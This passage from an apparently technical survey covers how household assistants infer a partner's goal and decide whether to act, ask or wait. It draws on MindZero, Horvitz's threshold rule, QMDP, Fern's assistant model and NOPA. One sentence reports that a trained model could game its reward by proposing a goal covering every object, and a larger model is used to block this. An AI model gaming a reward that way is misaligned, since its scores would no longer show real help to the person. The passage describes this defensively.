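| Probabilities for kitchen table, coffee table, dishwasher | Full reward | Reward without the entropy bonus |
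|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −1.10 | −2.13 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −1.79 | −1.79 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −1.17 | −2.27 |

The full reward is highest for the belief that Bayes' rule gives. Without the bonus, the model does best by claiming to be certain.

Training needs no labels of what each person wanted, because every term in the reward comes either from the small model's own answer or from an estimate of how well a goal explains the behaviour. A planning program estimated how likely the actions were under each goal in a simple grid world, and a much larger language model did so in the household tasks. The larger model also judged whether each goal was plausible, because the small model could otherwise raise its reward by proposing a goal that includes every object in the home, which would make almost any action look sensible. The method therefore still relies on the planning program or the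 larger model for knowledge of how people pursue goals.

In the grid world, the partner wants to put two of eight objects next to each other. The household tasks come from an online version of Watch-And-Help, where every method used the planner from NOPA to choose helpful actions based on its belief.

| Source of the goal estimate | Speedup, grid world | Speedup, household |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, before training | 1.4% | 2.3% |
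| The same model trained with MindZero | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup in the grid world because their predictions kept changing, so the assistant kept turning round before it had picked anything up. The comparison is not quite fair because MindZero's instructions explained that the partner always fetches the nearer object first, a hint the untrained models did not get. The household result is better evidence, but MindZero's margin over Gemini-3-Flash is small given that there were only 16 test episodes, and both commercial models are about a year old. Training did little for one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which had to learn the answer format first and ended with a speedup of 4.3%.

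When Zhang, Lu and colleagues removed parts of the method, the household speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3% if the answer contained only one goal, and to 5.2% without the entropy bonus. Evidently, an assistant that keeps several guesses but becomes certain of one too soon can do worse than one that makes a single guess.

The assistance tests excluded slower model-based methods because they take too long to run during a task. MindZero was instead compared with them on two-choice questions about what a person in a household scene wants or believes. One such method, AutoToM, has a language model propose and weigh explanations when the question is asked. With the small Llama-3.2-3B model, AutoToM answered 51.0% correctly, little better than chance, while MindZero answered 77.8% correctly with about a fifth of the computation. AutoToM reached 80.2% when it ran on Gemini-3-Flash. MindZero's advantage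 is therefore mostly that it gets good answers from a small, fast model.

Twelve students then took the partner's role in four simulated household tasks. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model sped them up by 2.6% on average, MindZero by 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash by 23.4%. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Despite its average speedup, the untrained model slowed the students down in one task, where they needed 47 steps alone, 58 with that model and 44 with MindZero.

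### When the true goal is missing

Suppose the partner is taking the forks out to the terrace, a goal that is not on the assistant's list. Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals. Say the partner makes three moves towards the door, each with a likelihood of 0.04 if the goal is the coffee table and 0.02 under either other goal. The belief after the three moves is 0.161, 0.774 and 0.065, the same as after one clear step towards the coffee table.

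The difference is visible only before the assistant rescales the numbers. The products for the clear step add up to 0.31, whereas the sums for the three moves towards the terrace average about 0.03. A run of actions that are improbable under every goal suggests that the list of goals may be incomplete.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that uses this sign by estimating β together with the person's objective. If β is low under every objective, the robot should trust none of them. In one example, a person pushed a robot arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot could only represent how far the cup should be from the table. With β fixed, the robot interpreted the push as a preference about distance, and its movements began to oscillate. When it estimated β,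 it learned much less from the push.

A low β can also mean that the goal is on the list and the partner is clumsy. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise, especially when its list is so long that almost any single action fits something on it. The partner may have to take many varied actions before no listed goal fits them all. Another approach is to extend the list during the task, as BALI does. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a method that proposes new goals based on what someone has done so far and then weighs them by inverse planning.

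### A partner who explores, errs or changes course

A partner who opens three cupboards before finding the plates looks aimless only if the assistant assumes the partner already knows where the plates are. The Boltzmann model cannot represent this searching well because it treats every wrong step as a separate error. People more often plan a few steps ahead, follow a mistaken plan consistently, and then turn back.

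*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models the partner as a planner who looks a limited distance ahead, acts, and plans again. In one gem puzzle, a player picked up a key, went on, and then had to go back for a second key. The Boltzmann method still favoured the wrong gem after the player had turned back, because it assigns a fairly high probability to undoing earlier moves. The planning model switched to the right gem, as people watching the scene did. Over ten such scenes, its estimates correlated at 0.89 with the judgments of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann method. In the log, the Boltzmann method's failure appears as a belief that hardly changes when the partner doubles back.

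A partner who changes their mind can look similar, but the old evidence is then misleading. If the assistant assigns the old goal a probability of 0.99 and the new one 0.01, and each new step is eight times as likely under the new goal, the assistant needs three steps to change its best guess. Until then, it may be fetching things the partner no longer wants.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, detect a change of goal by looking for the point at which no recipe explains all the actions that still seemed relevant. In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers began a berry smoothie and then put the yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot treated this as a switch, kept the earlier actions that also suited other recipes, and soon inferred that the new goal was a fruit parfait. A Bayesian method that allowed for a change of goal at every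 step did not recognize the new goal until the end. The new method was also better at following switches in simulations covering 870 pairs of recipes, but it needs a complete list of recipes and many examples of how to make each one.

### A partner who reacts to the assistant

If the assistant wrongly guesses that its partner wants to eat at the coffee table and puts plates there, an easy-going partner may bring the forks over and eat there anyway. The assistant then sees the partner walk to the coffee table and becomes more confident in its guess, although its own action caused the move. This failure is hard to detect because the prediction comes true. The best clue is that the assistant's confidence rises only after it has acted, and the partner's moves follow the assistant's.

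In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), the robot estimates the partner's goal and adaptability together, where adaptability is the probability that the partner will switch to a goal the robot has indicated. If the partner is very adaptable, a step towards the coffee table is weak evidence of what they originally wanted. But adaptability is not a fixed trait. *RILI* (2022) points out that people respond differently to the same robot behaviour, and that one person's response can change over time.

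Two agents that keep adjusting to each other can also fail to make any progress. This happened to CLIPS and its simulated partner in one household run with continuous updating. In the log of such a run, both agents are busy but get no closer to the goal.

### Confidence that comes too early

An assistant can become overconfident by counting the same evidence several times, even when its list of possible goals includes the true one and the partner behaves sensibly. Five steps across the kitchen may all follow from a single decision to go to the sink, but an assistant that treats them as five independent clues will become too sure of why the partner is going there.

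Another cause is discarding unlikely goals to save time. This sets their probability to 0, and multiplying 0 by a likelihood can never raise it. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues therefore sometimes restore discarded goals if the current state of the world is close to one that satisfies them.

An assistant is overconfident when its stated probabilities are higher than the rate at which it turns out to be right, for example when the goals it rates at 0.9 are correct only 60% of the time. Within a single run, the warning sign is that it gives one goal a probability near 1 and later switches to another. Waiting for more evidence can also fail. Patel and Chernova point out that when there are many possible goals, the assistant may take so long to settle on one that there is no time left to help.

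## Calculating whether to act, ask or do nothing

The simplest way to turn a belief into a decision is the threshold rule that Horvitz derived in 1999 for an assistant that can offer one service, which its partner either wants or doesn't. The service could be putting two plates on the kitchen table, and p would be the assistant's probability that the partner wants them there.

### From four outcomes to one threshold

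Horvitz gives each of the four outcomes (the two errors and the two correct choices) a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the user.

| | Help wanted (probability p) | Help not wanted (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | u(act, wanted) | u(act, unwanted) |
| **Do nothing** | u(nothing, wanted) | u(nothing, unwanted) |

Comparing the expected utilities of the two rows depends only on the differences within each column, so two numbers are enough:

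B = u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted), the benefit of acting when the partner wants help

L = u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), the loss from acting when they don't

Acting has the higher expected utility if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L. Solving for p gives the rule:

act if p > L ÷ (L + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. In the running example, putting plates on the correct table saves ten steps and putting them on the wrong one wastes eight, so the threshold is 8 ÷ 18, or about 0.44. An assistant that acts whenever the partner is more likely than not to want help treats B and L as equal. If unwanted help did nine times as much harm as wanted help did good, the threshold would be 0.9.

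People can use the rule without putting numbers on the four outcomes. LookOut let its users set the thresholds directly, and Horvitz points out that any such threshold implies a set of values. Someone who sets it at 0.8 treats taking an unwanted action as four times as bad as failing to take a wanted one.

### Adding a question

Suppose the assistant can also ask "Shall I put plates on the kitchen table?", which costs the partner c steps. The partner answers truthfully, and the assistant acts on a yes and does nothing on a no. Asking is then worth B − c if the partner wants the plates there and −c if not, which averages out at p × B − c. This gives two more thresholds:

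- asking beats doing nothing if p > c ÷ B
- asking beats acting if p < 1 − c ÷ L

If asking a question counts as 3 steps, the assistant should do nothing when p is below 0.30, ask when p is between 0.30 and 0.625, and act when p is above 0.625. The table shows the expected steps saved at a few values of p.

| p | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0** | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | **1.0** | −0.8 |
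| 0.5 | 0 | **2.0** | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 4.0 | **4.6** |

As the penalty for asking (c) rises, the range of p in which asking is best narrows from both ends. The range disappears when c reaches B × L ÷ (B + L), about 4.4 steps here. At that point p is 0.44, acting and doing nothing are both worth 0 on average, and knowing the answer would be worth 0.44 × 10 = 4.4 steps. An answer is worth no more than that at any other value of p, so an assistant should never ask this question if c is five steps.

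The calculation slightly undervalues the question in the running example, because a partner who says no might still want plates on the coffee table. It also assumes that the answer is always right. If the partner mishears or misspeaks 5% of the time, the range for asking shrinks from 0.30–0.625 to about 0.34–0.57.

Pathak and Krishna's *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes unreliable answers from the start. A simulated robot arm has just failed at a task and can either attempt a repair based on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair costs 1, the wrong one costs 11 including the retry, and a question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. The robot should ask if its diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right. For example, if the diagnosis is 40%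 likely to be right, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80%, acting has an expected cost of 3.0 and asking 4.8. Raising the cost of a question to 6 lowers the threshold to 24%, and at a cost of 10 the robot should never ask.

### A partner who is absorbed or in a hurry

B, L and c depend on what the partner is doing at the time. In one of Horvitz's examples, an unwanted action is worse the more deeply the user is concentrating on something else, which increases L and raises the threshold for acting. In the other, missing wanted help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which increases B and lowers the threshold. The values below are again made up.

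| Partner | B | L | Question cost | Threshold without questions | Ask from | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 8 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| Absorbed | 10 | 20 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Absorbed, dislikes questions | 10 | 20 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hurried | 16 | 8 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.625 |
| Hurried, dislikes questions | 16 | 8 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.375 |

A larger B makes the assistant more willing to ask but doesn't change when it should switch from asking to acting. A partner who wants the help gets it whether or not the assistant asks first, so asking only protects against unwanted help. Likewise, a larger L doesn't change when the assistant should start asking.

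If the absorbed partner and the hurried one mind questions no more than usual, the assistant should ask them both more often than it asks the ordinary partner. But people who are concentrating or rushing usually mind questions more, and the range in which asking is the best choice then almost disappears. In that case, the assistant should mostly leave the absorbed partner alone and mostly act for the hurried one.

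Sometimes the assistant can avoid the problem by waiting for a better moment. Horvitz recorded how long LookOut's users spent on an email before opening the calendar themselves, and found that they took longer when the message was longer. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading.

### Doing less, but doing it correctly

The threshold formula explains why Horvitz prefers that an uncertain assistant do a smaller service correctly. Such a service usually has a smaller benefit, but the threshold falls if its loss shrinks even more.

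Suppose the assistant could take two plates out of the cupboard and leave them on the counter, saving four steps if the partner wants plates on the kitchen table and wasting one if not. Considered alone, this help is worthwhile when the probability that the partner wants them there is above 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20, less than half the threshold for carrying the plates to the table. With all four options available, the assistant should do nothing below 0.20, put the plates on the counter between 0.20 and 0.40, ask between 0.40 and 0.625, and take them to the table above 0.625.

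*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, extends the rule to any number of options. Each option's expected value, plotted against p, is a straight line, and the best option at any p is the one with the highest line. The best choice can therefore change only where two lines cross, and an option whose line is never highest is never the best choice. In the plates example, adding the option of leaving plates on the counter reduces the largest burden at which a question is still worth asking from 4.4 steps to about 3.7. An assistant that can provide good small services therefore has less need to ask.

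Tang and colleagues also warn that a fixed threshold can be wrong even if the probability is right. The assistant may be 70% sure that the partner wants something carried to the table, but a single cut-off ignores that the loss from a mistake is greater for a pan of hot soup than for two plates. Doing nothing can also have a higher expected value than in Horvitz's simple comparison, because the assistant can still help later.

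### Do people and language models choose this way?

People roughly follow the rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) base their account on expected regret, the amount someone should expect to lose by acting now rather than with full information. In one experiment, 125 people chose how a bartender should answer a customer who asks what drinks there are. When the customer's taste was unknown, they tended to have the bartender list everything if the menu was short, but more often had the bartender ask what the customer wanted if it was long.

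Another experiment had 118 people imagine receiving a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. They rated how likely they were to open a cabinet, ask which one, or do something else. People were much more inclined to ask when there were two cabinets than when there was one. A third cabinet made them no more likely to ask, although it reduced their chance of guessing right from a half to a third. People were also slightly more inclined to ask, and less inclined to act, in scenes where a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Ratings of imagined scenes are weak evidence of what people do in a real kitchen.

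Language models do much worse. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models of up to 32 billion parameters on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. The models could answer alone or take a score penalty to consult an expert. At the highest penalty, even a correct expert answer scored −0.5, whereas the model's own wrong answer scored 0. The models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of cases. A small penalty made several models ask more often than they did with no penalty.

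Much of the problem seems to be arithmetic. In a separate test with numbers alone, the models could read the stated costs and tell which of two numbers was larger, but given accuracies and costs they picked the better option only 59% to 69% of the time. When You and colleagues gave them the two expected scores, that rate rose to between 83% and nearly 100%. The six open vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested on robot failures were just as insensitive to cost. One asked every time, whether a question cost 1 or 10, and another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, whatever the cost.

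A designer can avoid this weakness by doing the calculation outside the model. In a trivia test by You and colleagues, an ordinary program compared the expected scores and chose between the model's answer and an expert's. It earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models did when they made the choice. The gain was about the same when the program used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in each answer, so even a rough probability was enough. For a household assistant, this suggests using a language model to estimate the goal and a few lines of code to decide whether to act on it.

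### Many goals and many steps

Horvitz's rule covers one service at one moment. But a household task has many possible goals and takes many steps, and what the assistant does now changes which actions will be useful later. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model accounts for all of this, but finding the best behaviour in it is too slow for an assistant that has to respond to its partner, so they use a shortcut.

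For each possible goal g, the assistant first imagines that it knows the goal for certain, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. Solving this gives Q<sub>g</sub>(action), the expected total value of taking an action now and then helping as well as possible towards g. The assistant then weights these values by its belief:

value of an action = sum over goals of P(g) × Q<sub>g</sub>(action)

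For each action, the assistant multiplies the action's value under each possible goal by the probability of that goal, then adds the results. It takes the action with the highest total, observes the partner's next move, updates its belief about the goal and repeats the calculation. It can do the slow part, solving the problem for each goal, in advance. Researchers call this rule QMDP, and CLIPS, the system by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, uses it to choose actions in its household tasks.

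The shortcut implicitly assumes that all uncertainty about the goal ends after the next action, because Q<sub>g</sub> is the value of continuing with full knowledge of g. This makes waiting look very attractive when the goal is ambiguous. In the running example, waiting is valued at 6.4 steps, far more than putting the plates on the kitchen table immediately, because the rule assumes that the assistant will know where they belong after waiting. If the partner's next move reveals nothing, the assistant makes the same assumption again and may keep waiting.

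For the same reason, the rule assigns no value to actions that provide information. It treats asking as waiting with three extra steps, because the calculation assumes that the assistant will learn the goal anyway, so an assistant using this rule alone would never ask which table the partner meant.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) uses the same approximation for robots that a person partly controls, and acknowledges that it performs poorly when the robot needs to seek information. The paper defends it for shared control because the person continually gives the robot commands, so the robot learns the goal without having to seek information. A partner setting a table reveals less about their goal during long pauses or when two goals share the same steps.

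Fern and colleagues offer two ways to change this behaviour. In one, the assistant looks a few steps ahead. It simulates how the partner might respond to an action, updates its belief after each simulated response, and applies the shortcut only at the end. The assistant then places some value on information, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The other change makes the assistant more willing to act. It simulates the partner finishing alone after the assistant's next action, instead of assuming perfect help afterwards. Waiting is then worth only what the partner would achieve alone, which is 0 in the running example. Any help with a positive expected value now looks better than waiting.

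### Help that the partner can ignore

Some help does no harm when it is wrong. If a computer suggests three folders for saving a file, a user who wants a different one can ignore the suggestions. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, defined a special case of the hidden-goal model for this kind of help and showed that a very simple assistant does nearly as well as one that knows the goal.

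In the special case, the assistant offers help before each of the partner's actions, such as opening the door it expects them to use. The partner is assumed to be competent alone and to accept any offered action they consider good for their goal, which gains them 1 point. Otherwise, they are assumed to do what they would have done anyway and lose nothing.

The partner would accept every offer from an oracle assistant, which knows the goal. An assistant's regret is how far it falls short of the oracle, so it equals the number of offers the partner rejects. The simple assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything seen so far, each with its starting probability. At every turn, it adds up the probabilities of the listed goals that each offer would suit, and makes the offer with the highest total.

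The proof that this works has four steps:

1. Suppose the partner rejects an offer and does something else. Every goal that the offer suited is now impossible, because a partner with one of those goals would have accepted.
2. If those goals held at least half of the remaining probability, at least half has gone.
3. If they held less than half, the partner's own choice settles the matter. The assistant picked the offer that suited the most probability, so the action the partner chose instead can't suit more. The goals it suits also hold less than half, and all the others are now impossible.
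4. Either way, each rejection at least halves what remains. After n rejections, no more than (1/2)<sup>n</sup> of the starting probability is left. The true goal is always on the list, so its starting probability P(g) can't be greater than this.

It follows that n is at most log₂(1 ÷ P(g)). Averaging over the goals gives the limit:

expected rejected offers ≤ sum over goals of P(g) × log₂(1 ÷ P(g))

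The right-hand side is the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. For eight equally likely recipes, the entropy is 3, so the partner rejects at most three offers on average, however long the cooking takes. For the probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the running example, the entropy is about 1.5. The limit grows slowly with the number of goals and could not exceed about 9.4 even for the 661 household goals in the NOPA study.

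There can be fewer rejections than the limit. If the assistant in the running example made a separate offer for each goal, starting with the most likely, the partner would reject zero, one or two offers, with an average of 0.7. But the limit can't be lowered much in general. Fern and colleagues constructed a case in which the expected number of rejections for any assistant is at least half of log₂ of the number of goals, or 1.5 for eight goals.

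In practice the assistant doesn't know the exact starting probabilities. If it uses P′ when the true ones are P, the limit rises by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

added rejections ≤ sum over goals of P(g) × log₂(P(g) ÷ P′(g))

Treating the three goals in the running example as equally likely adds only 0.1 to the limit. An assistant that was 90% sure of the dishwasher and gave each table 5% would add 2.0, bringing the limit to about 3.5. If P′ gives the true goal a probability of 0, there is no limit. An assistant with little evidence about its partner's habits therefore does well to start with equal probabilities. This also guarantees that the number of rejections in any single run is at most log₂ of the number of goals.

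The result is surprising because coming close to the oracle is easy even though the best possible assistant is hard to compute. Fern and colleagues proved that the special case is still PSPACE-complete when the results of actions are partly random.

### Why the guarantee fails when help can do harm

The limit is on the number of rejected offers, so it is useful only if a rejected offer does no harm. Putting plates on the wrong table wastes eight of the partner's steps, so 1.5 such mistakes would waste 12. The simple assistant also never holds back. Because the model has no penalty for a wrong offer, the assistant makes its best offer even when there is only a 10% chance that the partner will accept, whereas under Horvitz's rule it would do nothing.

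Harm also undermines the proof, which depends on the partner being able to reject an offer and continue as before. The rejection shows the assistant which goals to rule out. But if the assistant wrongly puts plates on the coffee table, the partner can't continue as before. If they decide to eat there after all, the assistant counts its wrong guess as an accepted offer.

Even when help is harmless, real partners don't always accept it. Someone who prefers to open their own doors will reject a suitable offer, and the assistant will then permanently rule out the true goal. Probabilities that never reach 0 would avoid this, but the halving argument would no longer hold.

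Fern and colleagues report no similar guarantee for the general model, in which help can do harm. Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, provide one for a related problem, in which an assistant works over many rounds with a person who knows something it doesn't. In their method both sides learn, and over time they achieve on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best joint strategy would have. Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. Because the guarantee is for a long-run average, it is of little use for predicting how well an assistant will do the first time it helps someone set a table.

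### Opening doors and fetching ingredients

Fern and colleagues tested their rules on 12 graduate students in two computer games. In the doorman game, the player crossed a grid of 49 squares to collect items such as wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to enter each square. After each of the player's actions, the assistant could open one door, which closed again a step later. The player lost nothing if the assistant opened the wrong door, so this game fits the special case.

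| Assistant in the doorman game | Player actions saved |
|---|---|
| Opens doors at random | 25% |
| Belief-weighted rule with a fixed model of the player | 51% |
| Bolder rule, with a model that learns from the player's past games | 55% |
| Knows the goal | 78% |

Even the all-knowing assistant could not save every action, because the player always opened the first door. The assistants saved about 50% of actions even when players took roundabout routes, and players said they liked this tolerance. The savings are relative to the fewest actions an ideal player would need alone, so they may understate the benefit to people who make mistakes.

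In the kitchen game, the player cooked one of eight recipes using ingredients from two shelves. The assistant could open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, and could take several actions before giving the turn back. The player couldn't ignore the assistant's actions, so the guarantee for harmless help doesn't apply.

The bolder rule saved 64% of the player's actions, compared with 54% for the more hesitant one. Fern and colleagues observed that the hesitant assistant waited until it judged one recipe much more likely than the others, as expected from a rule that assumes the goal will soon become clear. The bolder assistant started fetching sooner, which saved more actions in this game.

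The result depends on how little damage the assistant could do. Fern and colleagues barred it from pouring ingredients into the bowl because pouring is irreversible, so its worst mistakes were errors like fetching the wrong ingredient or opening the wrong shelf. The bolder rule might well have lost its advantage if the assistant had been allowed to pour. In a real kitchen, an assistant that starts early might also get in the cook's way or distract them, and the game didn't measure either.

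Barring the assistant from pouring is also different from giving pouring a high penalty. With only a penalty, the assistant would still pour once it was confident enough, so an overconfident assistant would pour too often. Tang and colleagues recommend this kind of hard limit for serious harm. In their model, the assistant first removes any action it has no permission to take and any action whose chance of causing a severe loss exceeds a fixed limit. It then compares the expected values of the remaining actions.

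With simulated players, planning three steps ahead raised the savings in the doorman game only from 54% to 62%, and the assistant needed 2.6 seconds per action instead of 0.03. In the kitchen game, it made no significant difference. Planning for information should matter most when the assistant can ask questions, which neither game allowed.

### What a guess is worth in the running example

The calculation for putting two plates on the kitchen table now needs only the assistant's belief and the steps saved or wasted under each goal:

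| Goal | Belief | Steps saved | Belief × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen table for two | 0.5 | +10 | +5.0 |
| Coffee table for two | 0.3 | −8 | −2.4 |
| Dishwasher | 0.2 | −8 | −1.6 |
| **Expected value** | | | **+1.0** |

Taking the plates to the kitchen table has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = +1. This is Horvitz's calculation again, because the loss is the same for both of the other goals. Putting the plates on the coffee table has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6. If the assistant could only act on a guess or do nothing, it should take the plates to the kitchen table.

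The belief of 0.5 is only slightly above the threshold of 0.44, though. Guessing does more harm than good on average if the assistant overestimates the kitchen table's chances by more than about 0.06, or if carrying the plates back takes the partner more than ten steps instead of eight. The partner also never experiences the average, because each guess either saves them ten steps or adds eight, with equal probability.

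## Choosing help that suits several possible goals

Taking the plates to the most likely table is worth one step on average. Handing them to the partner is worth more, because it helps with either table:

value of handing over = 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 steps

The 0.8 is the combined probability that the partner is setting one table or the other, so the assistant doesn't need to know which. Help like this is conservative: it is useful, or at least harmless and easy to reverse, under several possible goals. Another conservative option is to leave the plates on a counter near both tables. Suppose this saves four steps if the partner is setting either table and wastes one step otherwise.

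| Help | Kitchen table (0.5) | Coffee table (0.3) | Dishwasher (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates on the kitchen table | +10 | −8 | −8 | +1.0 |
| Plates on the coffee table | −8 | +10 | −8 | −2.6 |
| Plates handed to the partner | +6 | +6 | −2 | **+4.4** |
| Plates left on the counter | +4 | +4 | −1 | +3.0 |

Handing over the plates also means the partner can lose at most two steps instead of eight. It stops being the best choice once the assistant is fairly sure of the table. If the dishwasher's probability stays at 0.2, taking the plates straight to the kitchen table is worth more only once that table's probability reaches about 0.69. After the partner's clear step towards the coffee table raised that goal's probability to 0.774, the two kinds of help are almost equal, at 5.9 steps for taking the plates to the coffee table and 5.5 for handing them over. The counter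 is best only when the assistant doubts that anyone needs plates, with a combined probability for the two tables between 0.20 and 0.33.

### A procedure for conservative help

1. List the goals that are still likely, with their probabilities.
2. For each goal, predict what the partner will do next and note every subgoal on the way, including intermediate ones such as a plate being in the partner's hand.
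3. For each subgoal, add up the probabilities of the goals that need it.
4. Consider what happens if the partner turns out not to need it, and drop anything that would then be hard to undo.
5. If the destination is unclear, stop short of it. Hand the object over or put it down within reach.
6. Compare the best remaining option with doing nothing, and do nothing if the option has a negative value.
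7. Repeat after the partner's next move, and put back anything that is no longer needed.

Adding up probabilities across goals matters more as the list of goals grows. The NOPA study has 12 goals for setting a table for one, two or three people. If all are equally likely, the assistant's best guess has a one in 12 chance of being right. But every goal needs a first plate and a first fork, and two thirds of them need a second of each, so the assistant can safely start fetching long before it can identify the goal.

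An assistant can safely take a step it can't undo if every likely goal needs that step. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be asked which kind she wants. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot makes it, even though this can't be undone. It then waits for Alice to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. If the robot chose the filling before asking, it would have to make another pie if she wanted either of the other two.

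On the podcast TalkRL, Shah used the pie example to argue against splitting an assistant into a part that learns what the person wants and a part that acts on the result. With that split, the learning has to end before the acting begins, so the acting part can't plan to make the crust now and ask later. An assistant that learns and acts together can make that plan, and it can also help during the task it is learning from, for example by getting out a mixing bowl when it sees someone collecting pie ingredients.

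Shah said that the paper describes agents that are optimal under its mathematical model, but not how to build them. In this model, the person and the assistant share a reward, but the assistant is at first unsure what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses how to solve such models at a larger scale.

Conservative help protects only the goals the assistant has considered. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) uses a simulated kitchen in which two sources disagree about what to cook. One gives cake a value of 3 and toast 0, the other gives toast 3 and cake 0, and both give pasta 1. The assistant's planning method tries to preserve its ability to satisfy other objectives it considers possible. When the assistant added the two sources together, it had only one objective, so it made cake or toast and did not save the flour. When it also considered objectives under which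 pasta was worth making, it saved the flour, so pasta remained possible.

### How NOPA scores a subgoal

Puig and colleagues built a version of this procedure into NOPA and tested it in the Online Watch-And-Help challenge. The challenge uses the same kinds of household task as the original Watch-And-Help, but the assistant sees no demonstration beforehand and has to infer the goal while its partner works.

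NOPA first uses a neural network to propose 20 plausible goals by comparing the home at the start of the task with the home now. The network's input leaves out the changes in between, because the researchers trained it on partners working alone, and the sequence of changes looks very different when an assistant is also moving things. For each proposed goal, a planner then predicts the partner's next 15 steps.

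Whenever the partner acts, NOPA uses inverse planning to discard any guess whose predicted plan does not include that action. One absent-minded step can therefore eliminate the true goal, whereas Bayes' rule with a Boltzmann model of the partner would only make that goal less likely. The true goal can return when the network proposes 20 new goals, which happens when no guesses are left or when the 15 predicted steps run out, whichever comes first.

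The assistant then looks for a subgoal to help with. NOPA describes the home as a set of relations between things, such as "plate on kitchen table" or "plate in partner's hand". The candidates are all the relations in the proposed goals, in the partner's predicted plans and in the home as it was at the start. Each gets a value:

V = w<sub>r</sub> × p × max(L<sub>M</sub> − L<sub>H</sub>, 0) − w<sub>c</sub> × L<sub>H</sub> − w<sub>m</sub> × [D(start, after) − D(start, now)]

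| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The value of making the relation true |
| p | The share of the remaining guesses in which the relation appears, either in the goal or on the way to it |
| L<sub>M</sub> | The number of steps the partner would need to make it true alone |
| L<sub>H</sub> | The number of steps the assistant would need |
| max(…, 0) | The time saved, which counts as 0 if the partner would be faster |
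| D(a, b) | How much two states of the home differ |
| start, now, after | The home at the beginning, at present, and once the relation is true |
| w<sub>r</sub>, w<sub>c</sub>, w<sub>m</sub> | Weights for the time saved, the assistant's effort and the change to the home |

The first term rewards help that is likely to be needed and that the assistant can provide sooner than the partner. The second subtracts the assistant's effort, and the third discourages rearranging the home.

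Suppose the first two weights are 1, the partner would need 20 steps to reach a subgoal, and the assistant would need 8. Leaving out the third term, the value is 12p − 8:

| Probability that the subgoal is needed | Expected time saved | Assistant's effort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 8 | +1.6 |
| 0.667 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 8 | −4.4 |

The assistant should therefore help only if the probability is above two thirds. In the running example, the kitchen table has a probability of 0.5 and the coffee table 0.3. "Plate in partner's hand" is part of the plan for either table, so its probability is 0.8. If the step counts were the same for all three, NOPA would hand the plates over rather than take them to either table. In practice, L<sub>M</sub> is somewhat lower for handing over, because the partner would pick up a plate before putting it down anywhere.

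With these weights, the assistant has to be more than twice as fast as the partner to help at all. If it needed 10 steps and the partner 20, the value would be 10p − 10, which is never positive.

Horvitz's rule separates the benefit of wanted help from the loss caused by unwanted help. NOPA's formula penalizes the assistant's effort whether or not the help is wanted, and has no term for the steps a partner wastes undoing a mistake. The third term penalizes putting plates on the right table as much as putting them on the wrong one, so it doesn't account for a partner having to walk eight steps to retrieve misplaced plates.

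### Standing still and putting things back

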